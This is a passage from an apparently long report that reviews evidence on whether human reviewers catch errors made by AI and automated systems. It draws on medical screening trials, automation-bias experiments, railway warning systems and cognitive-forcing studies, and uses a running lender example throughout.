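| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
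| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no role for the person |

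At level 6, management by exception, the machine goes ahead unless someone objects, whereas at level 5, management by consent, it waits for approval. The lender is now at level 5. At level 6, its software might issue each decision after four hours unless the reviewer vetoed it. The backlog would disappear, and the reviewer could spend three minutes on each file that looked odd. But at least 1,040 unread decisions would go out every day, and the reviewer's silence would count as agreement. Level 7 is similar if the person can still reverse the action afterwards.

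In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split each task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level for each stage. The lender might let software collect the income records and calculate what the applicant can afford, keep the decision at level 4, and have the software send the letter. They wanted designers to ask first how each setting would affect the person's workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the automation was and how much harm its errors would do.

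Later research supports treating the stages differently. The National Academies committee concluded that people are least likely to be unprepared for an AI failure when the AI helps them understand events, and most likely when it performs an entire function, from gathering data to acting. Researchers use the term "lumberjack effect" to describe how more automation improves performance while all is well but can worsen it when the automation fails.

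Some critics of the scale object, much as Hollnagel does, that it treats people and machines as interchangeable. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects its assumption that more automation means less human control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) illustrates Shneiderman's point with a digital camera, which automates focusing and light measurement but leaves the photographer in close control of the picture. This works well when the person can see the result and try again, but it is less help to a reviewer who has 1,200 files and is mainly short of time.

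### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence so far for the efficiency view is a Swedish breast cancer screening trial, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI or to Sweden's standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each woman's images.

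In the AI group, the program helped the radiologists detect possible cancers and sorted the examinations, sending some to one radiologist and the others to two. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in this group, against 73.8% in the group with standard double reading. In both groups, screening cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. An earlier analysis had found that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

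That saving came from having radiologists spend less time on examinations the program rated low-risk and keep second readings for the rest. Cutting two readings per woman by 44% leaves about 1.12, so if every woman in the AI group had at least one reader, roughly one in eight had a second.

The detection figures give the cancers found at screening as a share of those found then or in roughly the next two years. The reported rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Yet the number that appeared between screenings was only slightly lower, at 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial did show that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse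 on this measure, which was the margin its designers had set. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might have surfaced only years later, or never done any harm.

The trial also had no group in which AI worked alone. It shows that AI with one or two radiologists can do better than two radiologists without AI, but not whether removing the remaining radiologist would help or hurt.

### Giving each case to a person or a machine

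In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed separate roles for AI and radiologists. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three models. In the first, AI prepares the clinical background and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist begins and AI drafts the report. In the third, AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest. In a screening program, for example, AI might clear the normal images and pass only the abnormal ones to radiologists.

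The proposal responds to disappointing results from humans and AI working together. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study by Rajpurkar's team in which an AI model beat 78% of 227 radiologists on one measure of accuracy. The radiologists did not improve on average when they saw its advice, because they gave it too little weight. Advice helped most when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not, and uncertain advice made performance worse. Rajpurkar and Topol, quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, argue that separate roles avoid both this neglect and its opposite, automation bias.

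The formula for errors shows that dividing cases could work because review is far more likely to reduce errors where the machine is often wrong. Suppose that, of the lender's 12 daily mistakes, ten fall among 160 difficult files and two among the 1,040 clear ones. A reviewer who corrects half the mistakes in the difficult files can wrongly overturn up to five of the 150 correct decisions there before doing net harm. Among the clear files, the same reviewer can wrongly overturn only one of the 1,038 correct decisions.

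But the machine has to identify those cases correctly. The Swedish trial doesn't fully test this, because its program set how much human reading each examination received, whereas Rajpurkar and Topol would let the program exempt some examinations from human reading entirely. They want pilot studies and a certification process first, and Rajpurkar says current evidence doesn't favour complete automation.

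### Amazon's case against routine approval

Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer in Amazon's security division, argued more broadly against human approval in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he told *The Register* that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions begin well, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who answer every alarm on their first day and, after weeks of false alarms, miss a real emergency.

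Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a fuller version of this view in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* (2026). AWS argues that if every action needs approval, reviewers approve by reflex and take the blame for a job they could not have done properly. It wants fixed automatic limits outside the agent, and human approval only for actions with serious consequences, such as changing important live data or moving money. For each type of operation, the organisation should record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the record is good enough, the person can move from approving actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, and eventually stop reviewing them. AWS would keep some limits permanently and bring people back if results got worse.

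The weak point of this view is its reliance on the record of reviewers' decisions. If a reviewer accepts 300 recommendations in a row, the organisation could ordinarily be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. But if the reviewer accepted them by reflex, as AWS fears, the record is almost no evidence of their quality, and the organisation has to judge them by their outcomes. A software team may learn within minutes that a change has broken something, but the lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays.

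AWS sells a platform for building such agents, so it has a commercial reason to prefer automatic limits to human checkpoints. But Amazon has also found more human review useful in its own work. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) reported in March that Amazon's retail website had suffered four serious incidents in a week. Amazon said that only one involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal page. It still added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. AWS also argues, in *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, for keeping a person involved where a bad decision can deprive a family of its benefits.

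### Objections and replies

Letting a machine decide alone is most obviously dangerous when a case is unfamiliar. A program may give a confident answer to an application unlike any it has processed, and a system that refers only uncertain cases to people will then not refer this one. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that some studies still found doctors as good as AI or better, including on cases with unusual features.

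Supporters reply that people can audit a random sample. If the lender checks 60 of its 1,200 daily decisions, which takes three hours, and a faulty rule affects 60 applicants a day, the chance of catching at least one of them that day is about 96%. If the fault affects only six applicants a day, the daily chance is about 27%. The chance of having caught one reaches 95% after ten working days, by which time the fault has affected 60 people. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. Automatic checks can cover all 1,200 files, but they catch only faults that somebody thought to describe.

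Another objection is that nobody is responsible for the decision. Brandwine responds by tracing responsibility through the whole process. Amazon logs which employee an agent acted for, and the person who deployed an agent remains responsible if it causes an outage. This lets an organisation hold someone to account, but a refused applicant still has nobody who can change the result, so a lender would also need people to hear appeals.

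Appeals work best for mistakes that the affected person can see, so the audit has to catch the others. An applicant knows when the software refuses a loan, but someone it wrongly approves for a ruinous one has no reason to complain until they can't make the payments. A woman whose cancer the program missed doesn't know there is anything to appeal.

Loss of skill is harder to answer. Fitts and his colleagues warned in 1951 that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of their skill in manual control. Bainbridge proposed regular periods of manual work as a remedy, and the National Academies committee cites research in which such periods improved engagement and the retention of skill. An organisation that adopts this remedy has to accept slower and perhaps worse decisions during those periods. Emanuel and his co-authors treat the loss of skill as another reason to expect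 AI to pull ahead of doctors. But if relying on AI weakens doctors' skills, then letting AI decide partly causes the widening gap that would justify it, and fewer doctors will be able to take over when the system fails.

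## Can people catch the machine's mistakes?

The case for keeping a person in charge depends largely on whether that person notices when the machine is wrong, and the four views differ on this. The accountability view relies on reviewers noticing errors, because the power to change a decision is of little use to someone who can't see that it needs changing. Proponents of the efficiency view doubt that reviewers do notice. On the team view, this depends on the joint design, so the same reviewer might catch most errors with one arrangement and few with another. The engineering view depends least on reviewers, since its brakes should work even if nobody notices the error.

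The disputed quantity in the formula for when review reduces errors is *c*, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects. Suppose the lender estimates *c* by hiding the scores and giving its reviewer 100 files that the software got wrong. The reviewer decides 80 correctly, so the lender concludes *c* is about 80%. Experiments with nurses and doctors suggest the true figure could be far lower once the reviewer sees the software's answer.

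### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and colleagues at Ohio State University tested about 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses, and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Members of the team describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases, with an AI early-warning tool in four configurations:

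- no help from the AI
- a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- a chart of the patient's vital signs on which the AI had marked the relevant data
- both the percentage and the marked chart

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who turned out to have an emergency and low ratings to the rest. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

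These percentages express the change in concern as a share of the gap between participants' average ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients without AI. Suppose that gap is three points, with emergency patients rated 7 on average and the others 4. An improvement of 60% would raise an emergency patient's rating by 1.8 points, to 8.8. A loss of 100% would lower it by three points, to 4, the rating a nurse would ordinarily give a non-emergency patient.

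An average would hide this. Suppose the tool's predictions are either very good or very misleading, with effects at the midpoints of the two ranges, +60% and −108%. If nine predictions in ten are good, the average effect is

0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 108% ≈ +43%

A hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the tool. The average would stay positive until about 36% of the predictions were misleading. But if a nurse isn't worried about a collapsing patient, the patient may die, which is much worse than the nurse wasting a few minutes because she is slightly too worried about a stable one.

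The nurses and the algorithm seemed to have complementary strengths. The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses without AI handled easily, but when the nurses saw its misleading predictions, they misjudged those same cases instead of correcting the algorithm. They didn't reliably recognise when it was wrong. Follow-up analyses suggested that they had not stopped trying or decided to leave the judgement to the AI.

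Morey and colleagues call their method Joint Activity Testing. The tester chooses cases of varying difficulty, including some the AI handles well, some it handles only passably and some it fails. People then work through the cases with and without the AI, and the tester reports the results separately for each level of AI performance. Ohio State's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) presents two of these steps as minimum requirements before deployment: testing people and AI together, and covering the full range from strong to weak AI performance.

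Asking staff whether a tool helps is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. AI Frontiers cites a study by METR, an AI evaluation group, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

The nurse study has limits. Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated past cases, so they couldn't check on the patients in person. Joint Activity Testing also takes more time and expertise than testing an algorithm alone, though its inventors are building software to spread its use. Still, the study supports the team view's central claim, since measuring the nurses' skill and the algorithm's accuracy separately would not have predicted how the two did together.

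### Where combinations gain and where they lose

One experiment on one tool can't show how common this is. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as reading scans and predicting house prices, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

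The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison is strict, because an employer could match that standard only by knowing beforehand whether the person or the AI would do better. The combinations outperformed both people and AI working alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

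Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI was wrong on 27 images per 100 and the human-AI pair on ten, so people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%. In the hotel task, people introduced four more errors per 100 than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

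If that is right, supporters of the efficiency view have identified a real problem, because reviewers will tend to get worse at correcting a machine as it becomes better at the task than they are. But the person and the machine should be compared on the kind of case under review. A reviewer who understands the accounts of self-employed applicants could be useful on those files even if the software is better on average.

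The combinations also did worse mainly when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), as the lender's reviewer does. When people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), but could have been due to chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new studies, extract the results and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's run of 26 October 2026, which covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. As in the earlier analysis, combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but fell short of the better of the two (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The ranges of uncertainty overlap with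 those from 2024, so the larger estimate doesn't establish that the shortfall has grown.

The update also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which fits Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal to give radiologists and AI separate roles. The finding is only an association, and the researchers checked just 30 papers themselves at each of the system's three main stages. Neither analysis measured how many of the machine's errors people caught, which requires experiments with deliberate errors.

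### Doctors with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced these suggestions, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

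| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these images right. The comparison is with accuracy when the suggestions were correct, rather than when there were none, so part of the drop reflects the loss of good advice.

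In a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, they detected a median of 71% of the cancers when reading alone and 39% with the AI. The AI had marked nothing in these cases, so the readers had no wrong suggestion to reject, but they took less notice of what they would otherwise have seen.

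This is consistent with the Swedish screening trial, where detection rose with AI, because a program can help readers find more cancers overall while making them more likely to miss the ones it misses. But it complicates the plan to have people check only what the machine flags. Sánchez suggests that AI may help most when a doctor can check its output easily, for example by looking at a marked spot, and less when checking a diagnosis takes as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. It also doesn't cover cancers the program fails to mark, since the reader then has no particular place to look.

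People may respond to human advice in the same way. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. So if the lender had a second employee check the reviewer's work, that employee might repeat the reviewer's mistakes if they saw the reviewer's decisions before forming their own judgment.

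Training is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 physicians that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

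Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice that included errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians still reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of those cases. That is much worse than 90%, but far from blind acceptance. However, some physicians may never have consulted the bad advice.

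As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI. Still, 20 hours of training was not enough to protect these physicians, which is a warning for any organisation that plans to meet its AI Act duties mainly through a course on automation bias.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Reviewers have to tell good advice from bad, and urging them to be more sceptical may only make them reject more of both.

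### What happens to skill over time

Reviewers might also lose the ability to judge without the machine. The most cited evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to mark possible growths on the screen. The study compared only examinations done without the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

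The two groups of patients differed, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect how much they found. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The fall is more striking because the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

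A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
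| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' rise with AI was statistically significant. They showed no clear lasting gain or loss afterwards.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may therefore be a temporary habit that fades once the tool is gone. That would reassure a hospital that removes its AI, but it would be less reassuring for one whose system suddenly crashes, because its doctors would be in much the same position as the Polish ones.

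The Norwegian result is also compatible with a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range ran from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise. Since AI hadn't improved their detection, they may have had little reason to rely on it. The count also left out growths under 5 mm, so a decline in finding those could have gone unnoticed. Together the two studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry, but they don't establish how large it is or how long it lasts.

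Older research examines how automation can also weaken people's ability to step in when the machine fails. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. They found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened recovery from failures, a pattern known as the lumberjack effect. Recovery was most likely to suffer when the automation chose the action as well as analysing information.

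In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic with one of two kinds of automation. For half of the students, the automation highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether the two would come too close, which counted as a conflict. For the other half, the automation moved one of the aircraft by itself. In both groups, it missed six of 30 conflicts. Students who had been making the decisions resolved the missed conflicts faster than those whose automation normally acted for them. Students in both groups resolved fewer missed conflicts when their workload was above their own average.

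This suggests that the lender's software should collect the records and mark discrepancies, and leave the decision to the reviewer. The reviewer would take longer without a recommendation, so the pace limit would have to fall. This change wouldn't remove the problem, because in the nurse study, marks on the chart influenced judgement in the same way as predictions did, though less strongly.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces at all, because complex systems behave unpredictably and differ in kind from simple ones. Their objection is a good reason not to assume that an effect measured in students will be the same size in controllers. It is a weaker reason to doubt the direction of the effect, which recurs in several fields. The objection also applies equally to laboratory results that favour automation.

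### Are the laboratory error rates unrealistic?

Defenders of human review can object that these experiments contain far too many errors to be realistic. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into half the cases, whereas the lender's software is wrong in 1% of files. For this reason, Sánchez treats the mammogram results as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, not as an estimate of the harm in ordinary screening.

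Total harm does shrink as errors become rarer, as the objection says, but people don't necessarily catch a larger share of rare errors. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to make their product credible. The lender's reviewer would see an average of 99 correct recommendations for each wrong one, which probably builds more trust. Nobody in these studies measured the catch rate at one error in a hundred, partly for practical reasons. To see 12 errors, as the radiologists did, the lender's reviewer would have to check about 1,200 files properly, which would take sixty hours.

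A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose 40 of the lender's 1,200 daily applicants are self-employed, and the software gets 12 of them wrong and everyone else right. Its overall error rate is 1%, but its error rate for the self-employed is 30%, the same as in the mammogram experiment.

Some deployed systems are worse than their users know. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time and had no practical way to work out the overall error rate. An organisation therefore can't dismiss the laboratory figures until it has measured its own system's errors, including those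 in small groups of cases.

### Would better explanations help?

Others reply that reviewers miss errors because the machine doesn't explain itself. The evidence that explanations help is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, and in the nurse study, adding marked charts to the predictions did not significantly change the results. The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI that explained its output. But that gain was measured against people working alone, and it could come from accepting good advice more readily, without catching more bad advice.

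Explanations can even make mistakes harder to catch. Many are approximations that a separate method produces after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the program reached it. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation of this sort can make doctors trust the program more without helping them tell correct output from incorrect output.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful account. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that in most, participants were not told the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

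When people got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people got both, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the range of uncertainty included zero. This makes sense, because an explanation gives people something to check the outcome against. A reviewer who reads "refused because of irregular income" and later learns that many such borrowers repaid can start to distrust that reason.

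The finding rests on few studies, and none of them varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies that provided feedback might explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it. They also note that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable. Feedback would therefore help the lender less, because its repayment records take years to arrive.

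The lender could shorten the wait by having its reviewer practise on old files and see the outcome after each decision. This would teach the reviewer something about bad approvals but very little about wrong refusals, which leave no repayment record.

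## Do approval steps and forced pauses restore judgement?

Reviewers may miss the machine's errors simply because they accept its answers too quickly. If so, the lender could disable the "approve" button for 30 seconds, or hide the software's score until the reviewer has entered their own decision. Both hold points are inexpensive and require a little more than a click, but they work only if reviewers use the pause to think. Railways have the longest experience of asking operators to confirm that they are paying attention.

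### A warning that drivers cancel by habit

Many trains have a vigilance device, which sounds an alarm if the driver hasn't touched the controls for a while and applies the brakes if the driver still does nothing. It can stop a train whose driver has collapsed. But pressing a button to answer the alarm takes so little thought that it shows only that the driver can press it.

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) adds information about the track ahead. It has been the national system on main lines since the 1950s, according to the rail industry's *AWS & TPWS Handbook* (2015). As a train approaches a signal, a bell means the signal is green and a horn means it is yellow or red. The driver can press a button to stop the horn and keep control of the train, and a display on the desk then shows that the last warning was a horn. If the driver doesn't respond to the horn, the system applies the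 emergency brake.

Train drivers sometimes cancel a warning and then pass a red signal anyway. McLeod, Walker and Mills investigated this for Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*. Of 277 drivers who answered a questionnaire, 155 (56%) said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once, though most of these said it had happened only a few times. In seven of the 11 warnings in a small sample from a train's recorder, the driver was pressing the cancel button before the horn began, apparently after seeing the track magnet that triggers it. In the other four, the driver took 0.6 seconds on average to press the button.

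The recorder data cover one driver on one day, and an early press isn't necessarily careless, since a driver who can already see the signal may know what to do. After five of the 11 warnings the driver accelerated, which McLeod and colleagues consider mostly legitimate. But cancelling warnings without needing to brake is also how the habit forms. The horn sounds the same for yellow and red signals, and the railway had also started using it for speed restrictions and some level crossings, so drivers often heard it when they didn't need to brake. In incident data from 1996 to 2002, the most common reason for passing a red signal was that the driver didn't respond to a caution signal. In those cases, the driver had cancelled the warning correctly but not braked.

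The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found the same weakness in Queensland. Its safety notice *Design of the automatic warning system (AWS)* covers a train that passed a red signal in January 2018. The operator, Queensland Rail, concluded that the driver had probably acknowledged the warning unconsciously. It planned to make the alert louder for yellow and red signals and quieter for green ones. ATSB doubted that this would help much, because the alert for red would still sound like the one for yellow. It raised the problem again in *Automatic warning system alert limitations* and closed that issue as "not addressed".

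Queensland Rail is introducing an automatic train protection system, the European Train Control System, on parts of its network. It shows the driver the maximum permitted speed and the distance to the point where the train must stop. It also calculates the braking curve, much as the engineers' automatic brake does for a car, and applies the brakes if the train is going too fast to stop in time. The driver can't prevent this by pressing a button, because the system responds to the train's speed. The ATSB expects fewer trains to pass red signals with the system. It would make safety depend less on the driver's attention, but there is no reason to think it would make drivers more attentive.

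### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing requires more than an acknowledgement. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may have to complete a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or explicitly rule out an alternative before they decide. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on people using AI advice. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and suggested replacements, with reasons.

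In two simple designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. In the three forcing designs, they had to ask for it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | AI advice at once | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
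| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy in choosing ingredients by 41 percentage points. Forcing recovered 19 of those points, but people who had no AI still did far better on these meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first is better than waiting.

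Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all the meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the averages imply that when it was right, participants found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. This gap may be due to chance, but even a small loss matters when the AI is rarely wrong. If both changes carried over to the lender, each day the reviewer would catch about two more of the software's 12 errors but wrongly overturn about 59 more of its 1,188 correct decisions.

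People who enjoy effortful thinking also gained more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant, although both groups got better at finding the ingredient.

The more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) reports a similar conflict between popularity and accuracy in styles of AI advice. Of the styles meant to make people reflect, the one that raised accuracy most ranked only third in popularity. An organisation that lets staff choose the review screen they like most may therefore get a poor one.

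A gentler method is to give people part of the explanation and let them work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong and colleagues (2025) had 264 people look for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. In both tasks, as in the meal experiment, an attentive person could check much of the answer against what was on the screen.

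### Doctors and an AI that stops working

Forcing did not help when the evidence was harder to interpret and the participants had medical training. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people in Germany: 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced doctors. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system, which the researchers said had been 96% accurate in validation.

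Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened first, gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

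Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the group that had to decide first scored 52%, against 65% for the other group. The AI was always wrong by then and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected all its advice would have scored 100%. The group that decided first ended up agreeing with it on 48% of the recordings.

These participants could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts, since the answers they gave before seeing the AI's did not get significantly worse over the experiment. But their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked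 directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

The study is better evidence that forcing failed to help than that it did harm. The pattern over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but with 24 people per group and widely varying scores, a gap of 12.5 points in a single block could be due to chance. Schlicker and colleagues list other limits. Many participants were still in training, and all of them worked in a quiet room without a patient or other clinical information. The AI failed quickly and always in the same order. Because the last block combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, the researchers can't tell which mattered more. They expect real faults to be more varied and sometimes subtler, and they expect fatigue and time pressure to make oversight harder.

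A hospital might still benefit from collecting a first answer, even if the doctor then abandons it. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the doctor's first answer will match the AI's in

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of cases. If the AI's accuracy falls to zero, the match falls to 20%. A program that counted these matches could detect the failure while the doctor was still deferring to the AI. Schlicker and colleagues likewise want hospitals and developers to watch for faults across many cases, since they are better placed to do so than a doctor who is treating patients under time pressure.

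### Telling people which answers to doubt

A person who has formed their own view still has to choose between it and the machine's. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial of wrong advice in Pakistan, tried to help physicians make that choice (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). They gave 72 physicians six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had trained in using such programs, for at least ten hours according to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder.

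Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. In the team's earlier trial, wrong advice had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, although that trial used an older model.

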